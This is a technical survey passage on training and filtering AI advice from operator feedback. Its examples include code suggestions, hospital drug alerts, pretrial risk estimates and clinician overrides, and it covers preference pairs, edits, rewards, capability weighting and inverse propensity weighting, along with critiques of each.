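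A model can also predict acceptance accurately without examining the suggestion. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed about 66,000 suggestions made to 113 developers at a large technology company. Their model predicted the response with 97.3% accuracy on later data from the same company, compared with 57.4% for the filter the company was using. The reported error rates imply that developers accepted about 10% of these suggestions, so always predicting rejection would have been right about 90% of the time.

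None of the model's 12 inputs describes the suggestion itself. The two most important inputs are the version of the code editor and the share of recent suggestions that the developer accepted. Jiang and colleagues had tested the suggestion's length and its similarity to the surrounding code, but neither differed enough between accepted and rejected suggestions to be worth including. So the model would predict the same chance of acceptance for a correct line as for a faulty one offered at the same moment. A filter based on the model would mostly show fewer suggestions to developers who seldom accept them. This may spare them some annoyance, but it wouldn't select better code. The researchers have not tested the filter on developers at work.

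### Alert filters in hospitals

Hiding a useful drug alert can injure a patient, whereas a programmer who misses a useful code suggestion only has to do some extra typing. The reasoning behind P* still applies to drug alerts if we replace the time spent checking with the burden of the interruption, and the time saved with the harm avoided. If the benefit of heeding a warning is 1,000 times the burden of the interruption, the warning is worth showing even when the doctor has only a 0.1% chance of accepting it. That burden should include any attention the interruption takes away from other alerts, which is hard to measure. Even so, the cut-off should be lower for a warning about a lethal overdose than for a reminder about paperwork.

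In *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict whether physicians would reject an alert, using 6,453 prescriptions that had set off alerts at a Taiwanese teaching hospital. The model used inputs including the diagnosis, drug, department and physician's identity, and reached an AUC of 0.94. They propose that when the model predicts a rejection, the system suppress the alert or show a less intrusive notice, and that each physician receive a weekly email listing all the alerts. They did not test whether this would be safe, and a patient could take the wrong drug for several days before the email arrived.

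The best evidence from live use comes from a shingles vaccine alert in New York, which Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020) studied in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*. The alert led to an order only about 5% of the time. Individual clinicians' response rates ranged from 0% to 92%, so the model predicting acceptance relied heavily on each clinician's history. In a test on past visits, clinicians had ignored 6,475 of the 6,490 alerts that the model ranked in the bottom half. The researchers and clinical staff agreed to hide about half of the alerts, except at patients' first primary care visits, and expected to lose about 1% of orders.

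The hospital system then turned the filter on and off in alternate weeks for six weeks.

| Weekly average | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 6,124 | 3,541 |
| Alerts that clinicians responded to | 1,162 | 1,118 |
| Vaccine orders | 331 | 326 |

Alerts fell by 42%, while orders differed by only five a week. The count of orders is a useful check because it doesn't depend on knowing how clinicians would have responded to the hidden alerts, which nobody can observe. But the difference in orders is very uncertain, because there were only three weeks in each condition and orders varied considerably while the filter was on. Given that variation, the results are also consistent with a true loss of 40 orders a week, or 12%.

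Chen and colleagues did not measure how many patients later caught shingles. A missed vaccination reminder is also fairly easy to correct, since the clinician can raise the matter at the next visit. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about hiding warnings where the first mistake may cause harm. Because the filter depends so much on the clinician's habits, the reminder would also be less likely to appear for a patient whose doctor usually ignores it than for a similar patient whose doctor does not.

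Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center used predicted responses to suggest changes to alerts for people to review. In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 2,991,823 alerts, of which users had accepted 12.3%, and extracted simple rules from its predictions. One rule was that users seldom accept a breast cancer screening alert for a patient in a hospice, so the corresponding suggestion is to stop showing the alert for these patients.

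The process produced 1,727 suggested changes. Seventy-six fully or partly matched changes the hospital had already made on its own, and clinicians judged another 20 to be correct. Together, these 96 changes would have removed 278,807 alerts, or 9.3% of the total. About 92% of that reduction would have come from two alerts, a prompt for staff to confirm that an arriving patient is in bed and a notice that a review of home medicines is incomplete. Many of the remaining suggestions no longer served a purpose, including 425 about alerts the hospital had since retired.

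The review was necessary because an automatic filter would have hidden some alerts from the staff who were ignoring them. Clinicians refused a suggestion to silence an alert about patients with suicidal thoughts whenever the provider belonged to a particular behavioural health department. They replied that the department had no bearing on whether the alert was appropriate, and that its staff might need more training. They also refused a suggestion to stop reminders to record children's weights at one hospital, where low acceptance again pointed to a possible training problem.

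Vanderbilt University Medical Center announced that the 96 changes would have reduced interruptions "while maintaining patient safety". The study did not test the effect on safety. Liu and colleagues analysed old records and state that the effects on patients and on physicians' behaviour remain unknown. Agreement with the hospital's own changes is good evidence that a suggestion is sensible, but that evidence rests on staff judgement rather than measured outcomes.

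Studies in this area usually measure a filter's safety by counting the accepted alerts it would have hidden. Liu and colleagues report that an earlier filter of theirs could have removed 54.1% of medication alerts while hiding only 430 that users accepted, or 0.9% of those accepted. This measure doesn't account for alerts that were right but ignored. For example, a filter that perfectly predicted the overrides in the study of kidney alerts for outpatients would mostly hide warnings that the prescribers should have heeded.

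A safer approach is to look for evidence that the alert is wrong. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* uses records showing that a patient has tolerated a drug. Such a record is a reason to hide the allergy warning no matter how the doctor would respond.

Few hospitals have tried any of these methods. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten studies of AI methods for improving medication alerts in hospitals. Only two had put the resulting alerts into practice, and none had validated its model at another institution. A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, reports that filters trained on prescribers' responses were feasible in single-site studies.

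### Advising when it improves the decision

A system can predict the operator's behaviour and still aim for the best final decision. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, trained a model to predict when an algorithm would be more accurate than the person it advised. The task was to estimate the risk that a defendant released before trial would miss court or commit another crime. All the defendants had been released, so the researchers knew each outcome.

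The training data were 6,250 estimates from 250 people. Each estimate was labeled "advise" if the algorithm's estimate was closer than the person's to the actual outcome, and "do not advise" otherwise. In the new system, a person first enters their own estimate. The model then uses the case, the person's estimate and the algorithm's estimate to decide whether to show the advice. If it does, the person may revise their estimate.

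Noti and Chen tested this on 1,096 online participants, who each assessed 50 defendants. The score in the table is one minus the squared error, averaged over all estimates, so higher is better. The researchers counted any estimate above 30% as high risk.

| When participants saw advice | Score | Non-violators rated high risk | Violators rated low risk | Advice followed exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
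| Never | 0.719 | 52.6% | 36.3% | – |
| At random | 0.755 | 39.4% | 43.6% | 68.3% |
| Always | 0.770 | 38.0% | 41.8% | 30.5% |
| When the model predicted it would help | 0.781 | 22.9% | 51.4% | 73.5% |
| Only when the algorithm was in fact closer | 0.825 | 19.6% | 37.5% | 72.3% |

Participants made better estimates with selective advice than with constant advice, although they saw advice in only 37% of cases when it was selective. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, slightly higher than people with selective advice, but those people had slightly lower plain error. Perfect selection, shown in the last row, could score well above both.

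Participants also followed advice more often when they saw less of it. Timing could explain part of this, since the selective model tended to show advice when the participant's own estimate was worse. But the pattern also appeared within the group that received advice at random, where the correlation between how often people saw advice and how often they followed it was −0.23. Hiding unhelpful advice may therefore make the remaining advice more persuasive.

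Compared with constant advice, selective advice greatly reduced the share of harmless defendants whom participants rated high risk, but it raised the share of violators they rated low risk from 41.8% to 51.4%. A court concerned mainly with preventing new crimes might therefore prefer constant advice, despite its lower average score. The participants were members of the public, and judges may respond differently. The method also requires people to make a full judgement before they see any advice, and a busy clinic may not have time for that.

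Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, include the chance of acceptance in the training objective itself. If the operator accepts the advice, the final decision is as good as the advice, and if not, it is as good as the operator's own judgement. The expected error is therefore

P(accept) × error of the advice + P(reject) × error of the operator's judgement

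The developer can change only the advice, so its accuracy matters most when the operator is likely to accept it. The TeamRules algorithm also applies a penalty each time its advice contradicts the operator. If the penalty is zero, it contradicts the operator whenever this could improve the decision. If the penalty equals the loss from a wrong decision, it should give no advice, because the gain from correcting a mistake would be no larger than the penalty.

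The researchers tested TeamRules on simulated people. In loan decisions, one simulated person accepted advice only where their own judgement was already good. This person was wrong 22.0% of the time alone and 41.2% of the time with a system that always gave advice. TeamRules withheld its advice, so the error stayed at 22.0%. With a person who accepted advice exactly where they needed it, TeamRules cut the error from 22.9% to 11.1%, slightly worse than the 10.0% with constant advice. These tests assumed perfect knowledge of when each person would accept advice.

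Wolczynski and colleagues' TeamRules still hides any advice that the operator has less than a 50% chance of accepting. This did no harm in the simulations, because each simulated person was certain either to accept or to reject the advice on a given case. Real operators are less predictable. If a doctor would heed a correct warning 40% of the time, TeamRules would never show it, and the doctor would lose those chances to avoid a mistake.

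## Changing the advice itself from preferences, edits and rewards

A filter can only withhold advice. To improve the advice, the developer has to retrain the model that produces it. An operator's response to a single recommendation can serve as training data in several ways. Suppose the system recommends "start the drug at 10 mg daily" and the clinician changes the dose to 5 mg. The developer can record that the clinician preferred the 5 mg order to the 10 mg order, treat the 5 mg order as the right answer, or give the 10 mg order a low score. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that a single edit contains all three kinds of feedback, which researchers usually study separately.

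| Method | Input | Effect of one update |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Two options and the operator's choice between them | Raises the score of the chosen option and lowers the other |
| Corrected targets | The operator's edited version | Makes the model more likely to produce the edited version |
| Reward | A number for the model's own output | Makes the output more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative |

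### Preference pairs

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, presents fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to recorded choices as the standard way to build a reward model. After each pair, the algorithm adds the following amount to the chosen option's score and subtracts it from the other:

step size × (1 − predicted probability of the operator's choice)

Suppose the drug has a score of 1 and the referral a score of 0, so the model gives the referral a 27% chance of being chosen. If the clinician refers the patient and the step size is 0.1, the referral's score rises by 0.073 and the drug's falls by the same amount. If the model had already given the referral a 90% chance, each score would have moved by only 0.01. After many such pairs, the predicted share of referrals matches the recorded share. If 70% of clinicians refer, the referral's score ends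 up ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points, above the drug's, whatever the clinicians' reasons were.

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the advising model on the pairs themselves. DPO applies the same formula, but an option's score is now a constant times the logarithm of this ratio:

probability under the new model / probability under the original model

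If training doubles the probability of the 5 mg order and halves that of the 10 mg order, the 5 mg order leads by the constant times ln 4.

Both methods need two known options, but a log that doesn't link a rejection to the clinician's next order records only one. For an acceptance, Singh and colleagues pair the recommendation with whatever the clinician would have done by default, which nobody observed. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a customer support system that avoids the problem by showing the support worker two draft replies. The worker marks the better one, records whether they used it and why, and adds any missing information. A human expert and a language model then check these records for conflicts. This gives complete pairs, but workers have to do the extra work while serving customers.

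Singh and colleagues regard a modification as the most informative response. It supplies a complete pair and also shows that the recommendation was nearly right and in which direction it was off. That direction is clear for a dose but harder to define when the clinician swaps one drug for another.

### Edits as corrected targets

The simplest way to use an edit is supervised fine-tuning, which treats the edited version as the right answer. Each update raises the probability the model gives to each word of the edited text, without using the original draft. Suppose the model gave "10" a 70% chance after "start the drug at" and "5" a 20% chance, and the user changed "10" to "5". The update raises the chance of "5" and lowers the chance of every alternative.

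Misra and colleagues compared this method with DPO on writing summaries and emails. A small language model wrote the drafts, and a larger one played a user with hidden preferences, such as brief bullet points. The simulated user made every edit its preferences required in one condition, and only some of them each time in the other. After training each model on 10,000 or 20,000 edits, they tested it on 200 new tasks with a user who made all the edits. The table shows how much editing the drafts needed relative to their length, so lower is better.

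| Training method | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Corrected targets | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one objective | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Picking among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

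Copying partial edits hardly improved the summaries, because the edited text was still far from what the user wanted. DPO requires only that the edited version be better than the draft, so it worked better with partial edits. But when the edits were complete, DPO made the summaries worse than no training did. Combining the two methods worked best for summaries, but for emails DPO alone did as well or better. The last row comes from a system that tried the trained models in turn and increasingly used whichever one needed the least editing. This system was always close to the best option, though never the best itself.

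Misra and colleagues did not test the third signal, a reward based on the amount of editing, because it was difficult to implement. Their simulated users also had no deadlines, and the model could in principle infer everything they knew from the text and past edits.

Real operators often know more than the model. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,000 patient visits for which a commercial AI product had drafted notes from the conversation. They estimate that over 45% of the notes clinicians edited contain at least one change that the model's input doesn't support, such as the addition of a recent laboratory result. The addition may be accurate, but a model trained to reproduce it learns to invent laboratory results, because the real ones aren't in its input.

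Such edits are not publicly available, so Jeong and colleagues built a substitute from 5,821 hospital admissions. Three small language models drafted summaries of each hospital stay, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match the summary a clinician had written. The researchers then trained each model on the edited versions of its own drafts. All three models' summaries became closer to the clinicians' but less accurate. Qwen's score on a measure of shared medical terms rose from 0.25 to 0.38, while its accuracy rating, which reflects whether the patient's notes support the summary, fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

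The remedy is to undo the unsupported changes before training. GPT-5.5 split each edit into its smallest separate changes, checked each one against the patient's notes, and restored the original wording where the notes did not support the change. Models trained on the filtered edits kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy.

Nurse practitioners then compared summaries for ten admissions. In eight, they judged the untrained model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. In nine, the model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the untrained model. The sample is small, and the filter makes mistakes. For one set of drafts, it agreed with clinicians 78% of the time about whether the notes supported a change. A second filter, meant to remove edits that reflect personal style, agreed with experts in only 13 of 25 cases.

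The developer can still use the unsupported edits to learn which information the model should have received. If clinicians keep adding laboratory results, the product probably needs access to the laboratory system.

Some developers filter edits more strictly. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes a customer support system in which a language model and human reviewers check the workers' edits, and another model rewrites the poor ones. The training data includes only pairs in which the edited version is clearly better. The result therefore depends on the checking model's judgement as well as the workers'.

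### Accept or reject as a reward

Reinforcement learning can use a bare acceptance or rejection, because it needs only a number for each output. Jackson and colleagues explain how Cursor's completion model learns this way, using a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

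0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore gets more reward by showing a suggestion when *p* is above 25% and showing nothing otherwise. This cut-off resembles the filter's break-even point, except that Cursor sets it through the reward and the completion model itself learns when to show nothing. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

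The update rule, called a policy gradient, is

change in the model = step size × reward × the direction that makes this output more likely

Suppose a single number controls how often the model shows a suggestion in a given situation, through the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The model currently shows a suggestion half the time, and the step size is 0.1. Each acceptance raises the number by 0.0375, and each rejection lowers it by 0.0125. If programmers accept 40% of these suggestions, the number rises by an average of 0.0075 per suggestion, and the model shows them more often. If they accept 10%, the number falls by the same amount.

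These averages are valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can calculate the next update. Jackson and colleagues report that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The Copilot filter, by contrast, would have hidden some suggestions that programmers had accepted. Cursor now trains Composer on users' responses as well.

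A rejection used as a reward makes the model less likely to produce similar outputs but doesn't show what it should have produced instead, so the model has to find better outputs by trying out variations with users. That is acceptable for lines of code at Cursor's scale, but a clinic has far fewer decisions to learn from and can't suggest unusual treatments just to see how doctors react.

A reward model avoids much of this experimentation because, as Lambert explains, it scores new answers in place of a live user. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) applies this to the Meta AI chatbot. Its reward model learned from a million examples to predict whether a user would give an answer a "Love" reaction. Training combined this model with two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Reactions are optional, so a missing one is only weak evidence against an answer.

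Rejections are noisy too. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) reports on 9,370 suggestions that customer support workers rejected over four days. The researchers reviewed samples and estimated that 37.2% of the rejections came from workers' personal preferences or from optional steps. A reward of −0.25 for each of these would penalise many acceptable suggestions.

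### Sorting overrides before learning from them

Singh and colleagues propose identifying the cause of each override before deciding what that override should change. Their framework has five types of override. The paper reports no empirical test of the framework, and the override rates in its examples are hypothetical. Singh and colleagues work at Altitude, a company deploying such a system, and write that validation is under way.

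| Type | Why the clinician overrides | What the developer should update |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows something about the patient that the system doesn't | The patient information the system uses |
| Judgement | Has the same information and disagrees | The reward model |
| Workflow | Agrees, but lacks the time, staff or tools | Nothing |
| Protocol | Has to follow a rule of the clinic | The system's description of the clinic |
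| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice | The estimate of the clinician's capability |

For example, an experienced internist who rejects the SGLT2 inhibitor because the patient's potassium is 5.6 makes a judgement override, which counts fully in training the reward model. A nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on the drug and so refers the patient makes a capability override, which counts fully in estimating the nurse practitioner's capability but less in training the reward model. A clinician who runs out of time makes a workflow override, which the developer excludes from both the training and the capability estimate.

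Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so a classifier has to infer the type. A clinician who changes the dose but keeps the drug is more likely to be overriding because of context or judgement than one who abandons the whole plan. Repeated overrides in one area of medicine suggest a lack of skill, and so does rejecting advice that most highly capable clinicians, say 85%, accept. But a clinician who noticed something the others missed would also reject that advice.

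The classifier gives a probability for each type, since many overrides have mixed causes. It relies on the reward model and the capability estimates, which also rely on the classifier. Singh and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the three will settle on a stable answer. They suggest updating the classifier less often than the other two and starting it from clinicians' stated reasons and hand-labelled examples.

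The reward model also takes the clinic's payment contract into account. If insurers pay for each visit, a referral earns the clinic money and the delay carries no penalty. If they pay for results, such as controlled blood pressure, the delay costs the clinic money. Singh and colleagues argue that overrides made under pay-per-visit contracts would teach a system to copy billing habits, and that only contracts that pay for results produce data worth learning from. But they define the reward as a mixture of clinical and economic value, so the action with the highest score may not be the best for the patient.

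### Weighting clinicians by capability

In the framework, each clinician has a capability between 0 and 1 in each area of medicine, which can change over time. It determines the weight of the clinician's choices:

weight = b0 + b1 × capability

Both constants are positive. The weight then enters the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(clinician prefers *a* to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(weight × (*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*))))

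If b0 and b1 are both 1 and option *a* is better by one point, a clinician with a capability of 0.9 chooses it 87% of the time, compared with 77% for one with a capability of 0.2.

The weights are meant to prevent suppression bias, in which a model stops giving correct but difficult advice because operators who cannot carry it out keep overriding it. In Singh and colleagues' example, starting the drug is the right decision, but 70% of clinicians override it because their capability in treating heart failure is only about 0.2. An unweighted model learns that referral is better and stops recommending the drug. With weights, they argue, the acceptances from the other 30% outweigh the overrides, and the model learns to rank the drug above referral.

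Whether this happens depends on the constants. The paper gives no capability for the 30%, so we assume 0.9 and treat the outcome as a weighted vote among 100 clinicians with b0 fixed at 1.

| b1 | Weight at capability 0.2 | Weight at capability 0.9 | Vote for referral (70 clinicians) | Vote for the drug (30 clinicians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 70 | 30 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 84 | 57 |
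| 3 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 112 | 111 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 140 | 165 |

The drug wins if

30 × (b0 + 0.9 × b1) > 70 × (b0 + 0.2 × b1)

which simplifies to 13 × b1 > 40 × b0. So b1 has to exceed about 3.1 times b0. If the skilled clinicians' capability were 0.7 instead of 0.9, it would have to exceed 5.7 times b0.

The vote simplifies the full training objective, which applies the weight twice, once inside the preference formula and once as a multiplier on each record. Which option comes out ahead then depends on the squares of the weights, and b1 needs to exceed only about 0.9 times b0. Singh and colleagues require only that the constants be positive, which isn't enough to rule out suppression bias in either version.

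The preference formula also fits the example badly. Under this formula, clinicians choose more randomly as their skill falls, but even the least capable clinician picks the better option more than half the time because the weight is always positive. In the example, less skilled clinicians consistently avoid the same correct treatment, so their errors add up instead of cancelling out.

Singh and colleagues believe they are the first to separate competence from preference in learning a reward model, though related ideas are older. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) described how the reliability of feedback depends on a teacher's expertise in the relevant part of a task. Crowd-BT, a method from 2013, estimated each worker's reliability together with the scores of the items being compared.

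Tests on paid online workers suggest that weighting helps a little. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applied almost the same weighted formula to two sets of comparisons with known answers. In 250,249 judgements of which of two faces was older, weighting raised accuracy from 79.0% to 79.2%. In 11,763 judgements of which text was harder to read, it raised accuracy from 68.0% to 69.6%, and Crowd-BT reached 70.0%.

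The advantage grew when the researchers added simulated workers who answered at random, always picked the same side or gave reversed answers. The face data already excluded workers who had failed easy test questions, which may have left little for the weights to correct. Neither task resembles a clinic where most people share the same reason for avoiding the right answer.

The capability estimates would be useful even if the weights did not work. In another hypothetical example, experienced internists override the drug recommendation 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and early-career ones 80%. Singh and colleagues take the internists' rate as evidence about the recommendation and the increase across the groups as evidence about skill. The system could then keep recommending the drug to nurse practitioners but add the patient's kidney function and potassium level, a note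 that both are in range, a starting dose and a date for the next blood test. If overrides then fell, lack of confidence was probably one cause of the earlier overrides.

### When the majority is wrong

No one measures the clinicians' capability directly, so the framework estimates it together with the reward model. The developer alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the reward model fixed, and give each clinician a capability based on how well the model predicts their responses.
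2. Keep the capabilities fixed, and retrain the reward model with the new weights.

This is circular. Suppose ten clinicians start with equal weights, and seven wrongly refer the patient while three start the drug. The first reward model scores referral higher. It predicts the seven's responses well and the three's badly, so the seven might receive a capability of 0.9 and the three a capability of 0.2. With b0 at 1 and b1 at 5, referral now has 7 × 5.5 = 38.5 votes and the drug has 3 × 2 = 6. Referral's share has risen from 70% to 87%, and the next round will reinforce the mistake.

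*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) reports this in simulations of a similar method, which learns a reward and how much to trust each expert at the same time. With three reliable experts and one who tended to prefer the worse option, the method recovered the right reward in all 200 runs. With one reliable expert and three who preferred the worse option, it learned the reverse of the right reward every time. In groups of ten, it succeeded in about 99% of runs when reliable experts outnumbered those who preferred the worse option, and failed when the reliable experts were outnumbered.

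The simulated experts were wrong about everything, while unskilled clinicians may be wrong only about difficult treatments. If most clinicians respond well to the other advice on heart failure, the reward model could use those cases to identify the skilled ones, then give more weight to their responses about this drug. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which weights each comparison separately, likewise depends on most comparisons being reliable. Suppression bias arises where most responses to a recommendation are wrong, so the method needs information from outside the log in the cases it was designed for.

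Clinicians' credentials could give some protection against a mistaken majority. Singh and colleagues use qualifications, experience and specialty to set the initial estimates of each clinician's capabilities. But they also weight every override equally for the first four to eight weeks, and they want the estimates to change quickly as responses accumulate. The faster the estimates change, the less protection the credentials give.

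A clinician who accepts everything can also be rated as capable. The system recommends the action its reward model scores highest, so the model predicts acceptance, and this clinician's decisions always match that prediction. A colleague who correctly rejects bad advice agrees with the model less often and gets a lower capability rating.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use a measure that would help, which calculates a person's accuracy separately for each possible right answer and then takes the average. Someone who accepts everything is right in 100% of the cases where acceptance is correct and 0% of those where rejection is correct, so they score 50%, no better than chance. To use this measure in a clinic, the developer would need cases where rejection is known to be correct.

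Singh and colleagues recognise both problems. To deal with clinicians who accept too readily, they suggest keeping the weights small at first and watching for those whose responses hardly vary. They also warn that skilled clinicians may share a bad habit, which the weights would amplify. Another risk they raise is that the framework has no safeguard against learning to treat minority patients unequally.

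They answer the charge of circularity mainly by validating the finished reward model against patient outcomes. The developer sets aside some cases with known outcomes and checks whether the actions the model scores highly are associated with worse results. If they are, the developer rejects the model and retrains it with stronger initial assumptions about who is capable. The developer does not train the model on outcomes, so the check remains separate from the clinicians' preferences.

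Checking the advice against patient outcomes can avoid this circularity, but it requires a lot of data. Suppose that 10% of referred patients enter hospital within 90 days, and that starting the drug immediately cuts this by 26%, to 7.4%. Even in a randomised trial, the developer would need about 1,800 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Blood tests could reveal a difference sooner. With ordinary records, the developer would also have to adjust for why some patients got the drug and others a referral. If the check failed, the developer still wouldn't know which overrides had caused the problem, and by then the system might have stopped recommending the drug, leaving few new cases to learn from.

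## What the log leaves out and how to correct for it

An interaction log is incomplete in three ways that more data of the same kind won't fix. If the system never showed a piece of advice, the log contains no response to it. If a clinician referred a patient instead of prescribing a drug, nobody will see how that patient would have done on the drug. If operators look closely at only some of the advice, their considered responses come from an unrepresentative set of cases. Developers can partly correct for each gap if they know enough about why the information is missing.

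### Weighting by the chance of exposure

Suppose an advisory system receives 800 easy cases and 200 hard ones. It shows its advice with a probability of 0.9 in an easy case and 0.1 in a hard one. Operators accept 80% of the advice they see in easy cases and 30% in hard cases.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Advice shown | 720 | 20 | 740 |
| Advice accepted | 576 | 6 | 582 |
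| Accepted ÷ probability of showing | 640 | 60 | 700 |

In the log, operators accepted the system's advice in 582 of 740 cases, or 78.6%. If the system had shown its advice every time, they would have accepted it in 700 of the 1,000 cases, or 70%. The log overstates the acceptance rate because hard cases are 20% of all cases but under 3% of those in which the system showed advice.

Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each response by its propensity, which here is the probability that the system showed the advice. If an acceptance counts as 1 and an override as 0, the estimate for *N* cases is

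(1/*N*) × sum over shown cases of (response / propensity)

To see why this works, take a single case with propensity *p*. The system shows the advice with probability *p*, and the case then adds response/*p* to the sum. Otherwise it adds nothing. Its expected contribution is

*p* × (response / *p*) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = response

So each case contributes, on average, the response the operator would have given. In the example, the system shows its advice in only one hard case out of ten, and that case counts ten times because it represents itself and the other nine.

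If the system never shows advice in hard cases, the log contains no hard cases to weight. The formula then returns 64%, as if operators would have rejected all the advice in hard cases. Averaging over the easy cases alone returns 80%, as if operators would have accepted advice equally often in hard cases. The log shows only that the true rate is between 64% and 84%, depending on how many of the 200 hidden recommendations operators would have accepted. A filter with a fixed cut-off, such as the one Mozannar and colleagues designed for Copilot, causes this problem for every suggestion below the cut-off.

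Large weights also make the estimate noisy. In the example, one more acceptance in a hard case raises the estimate by a percentage point, and the estimate's standard deviation is about 2.5 points. If the system showed advice in only 1% of hard cases, the standard deviation would be almost 8 points.

### Ratings that are missing for a reason

People create the same kind of gap when they choose what to rate. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a film site where some users love horror and hate romance, and others the reverse. Users mostly watch and rate films they expect to like, so the log contains few of the low ratings they would give other films. Statisticians call the absent ratings "missing not at random" because whether a rating exists depends on what it would be.

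To measure the damage, the researchers took a set of 100,000 film ratings and filled in the missing ones, so that every user had a rating for every film. They then revealed about 5% of the ratings, with high ratings much more likely to appear, and tested two deliberately flawed predictors. One predicted five stars for some films that deserved one star. The other predicted five stars for an equal number of films that deserved four.

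| Predictor's mistake | True average error | Average error in revealed ratings | Average error after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts five stars instead of one | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Predicts five stars instead of four | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

A developer who trusted the revealed ratings would choose the predictor that recommends films people hate. Weighting puts the two in the right order.

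The researchers had set the propensities in this test themselves. When users decide what to rate, the developer has to estimate the propensities, and a small random sample helps a great deal. Suppose users rate 5% of all items, and that five-star ratings make up 20% of the log but only 10% of a sample in which users rated random items. The propensity of a five-star rating is then

0.05 × 0.20 / 0.10 = 0.10

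Schnabel and colleagues used this method on Yahoo song ratings. They trained on over 300,000 ratings that users had chosen to give and tested on ratings of songs picked at random. Weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99, even though they estimated the propensities using a random sample of only about 2,700 ratings. In a second dataset, about coats, they estimated propensities from recorded facts about the shoppers and the coats, and the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. The datasets differ in other ways too, but a few thousand random exposures may help more than a detailed model of why people rate things.

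### Position and attention

Exposure becomes a matter of degree when the system shows a list, because people look at the top more than the bottom. The resulting distortion in clicks is called position bias. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, split the probability of a click into two parts:

P(click) = P(user examines this position) × P(user clicks after examining the result)

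The propensity is the probability that a user examines a result. If users examine the tenth result a tenth as often as the first, a click on the tenth counts ten times as much.

To estimate these probabilities, the researchers occasionally swap the top result with one further down. Suppose users click the top result 30% of the time when it stays in first place and 6% of the time when it is moved to fifth. The result is equally relevant in both places, so users must examine fifth place about a fifth as often as first. The developer needs only these ratios, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which ranking scores best.

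In simulations, a ranking model trained on weighted clicks kept improving with more data and approached the quality of one trained on expert judgements. A model trained on unweighted clicks hardly improved, though it did better than the weighted model when clicks were scarce because its estimates were less noisy. Clipping can reduce the noise in the weighted model's estimates by raising any propensity below a chosen minimum to that minimum.

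Clipping is fairly safe because overestimating a small propensity does less harm than underestimating it. If the true propensity is 0.1 and the developer assumes 0.2, a click counts five times instead of ten. If the developer assumes 0.01, it counts 100 times, and a few accidental clicks can dominate training.

Joachims and colleagues then tried the method on a live search engine for scientific articles, using three weeks of clicks and one week of swaps. They mixed results from the weighted and unweighted models in one list and compared the clicks each model's results attracted. The weighted model got more clicks on 95 queries, fewer on 60 and the same number on 102. This is good evidence that the correction works, although the test measured clicks and not whether readers found the right article.

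*Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) corrects for position bias with fixed weights that rise from 1 for the top result to 2.51 for the tenth. The team first tried to learn the weights along with the ranking, and suspected that invalid clicks, malicious clicks and the way results appeared on the page had interfered. They based the fixed weights on click rates at each position instead. But lower results also get fewer clicks because they are less relevant, so click rates measured without swapping results can exaggerate position bias.

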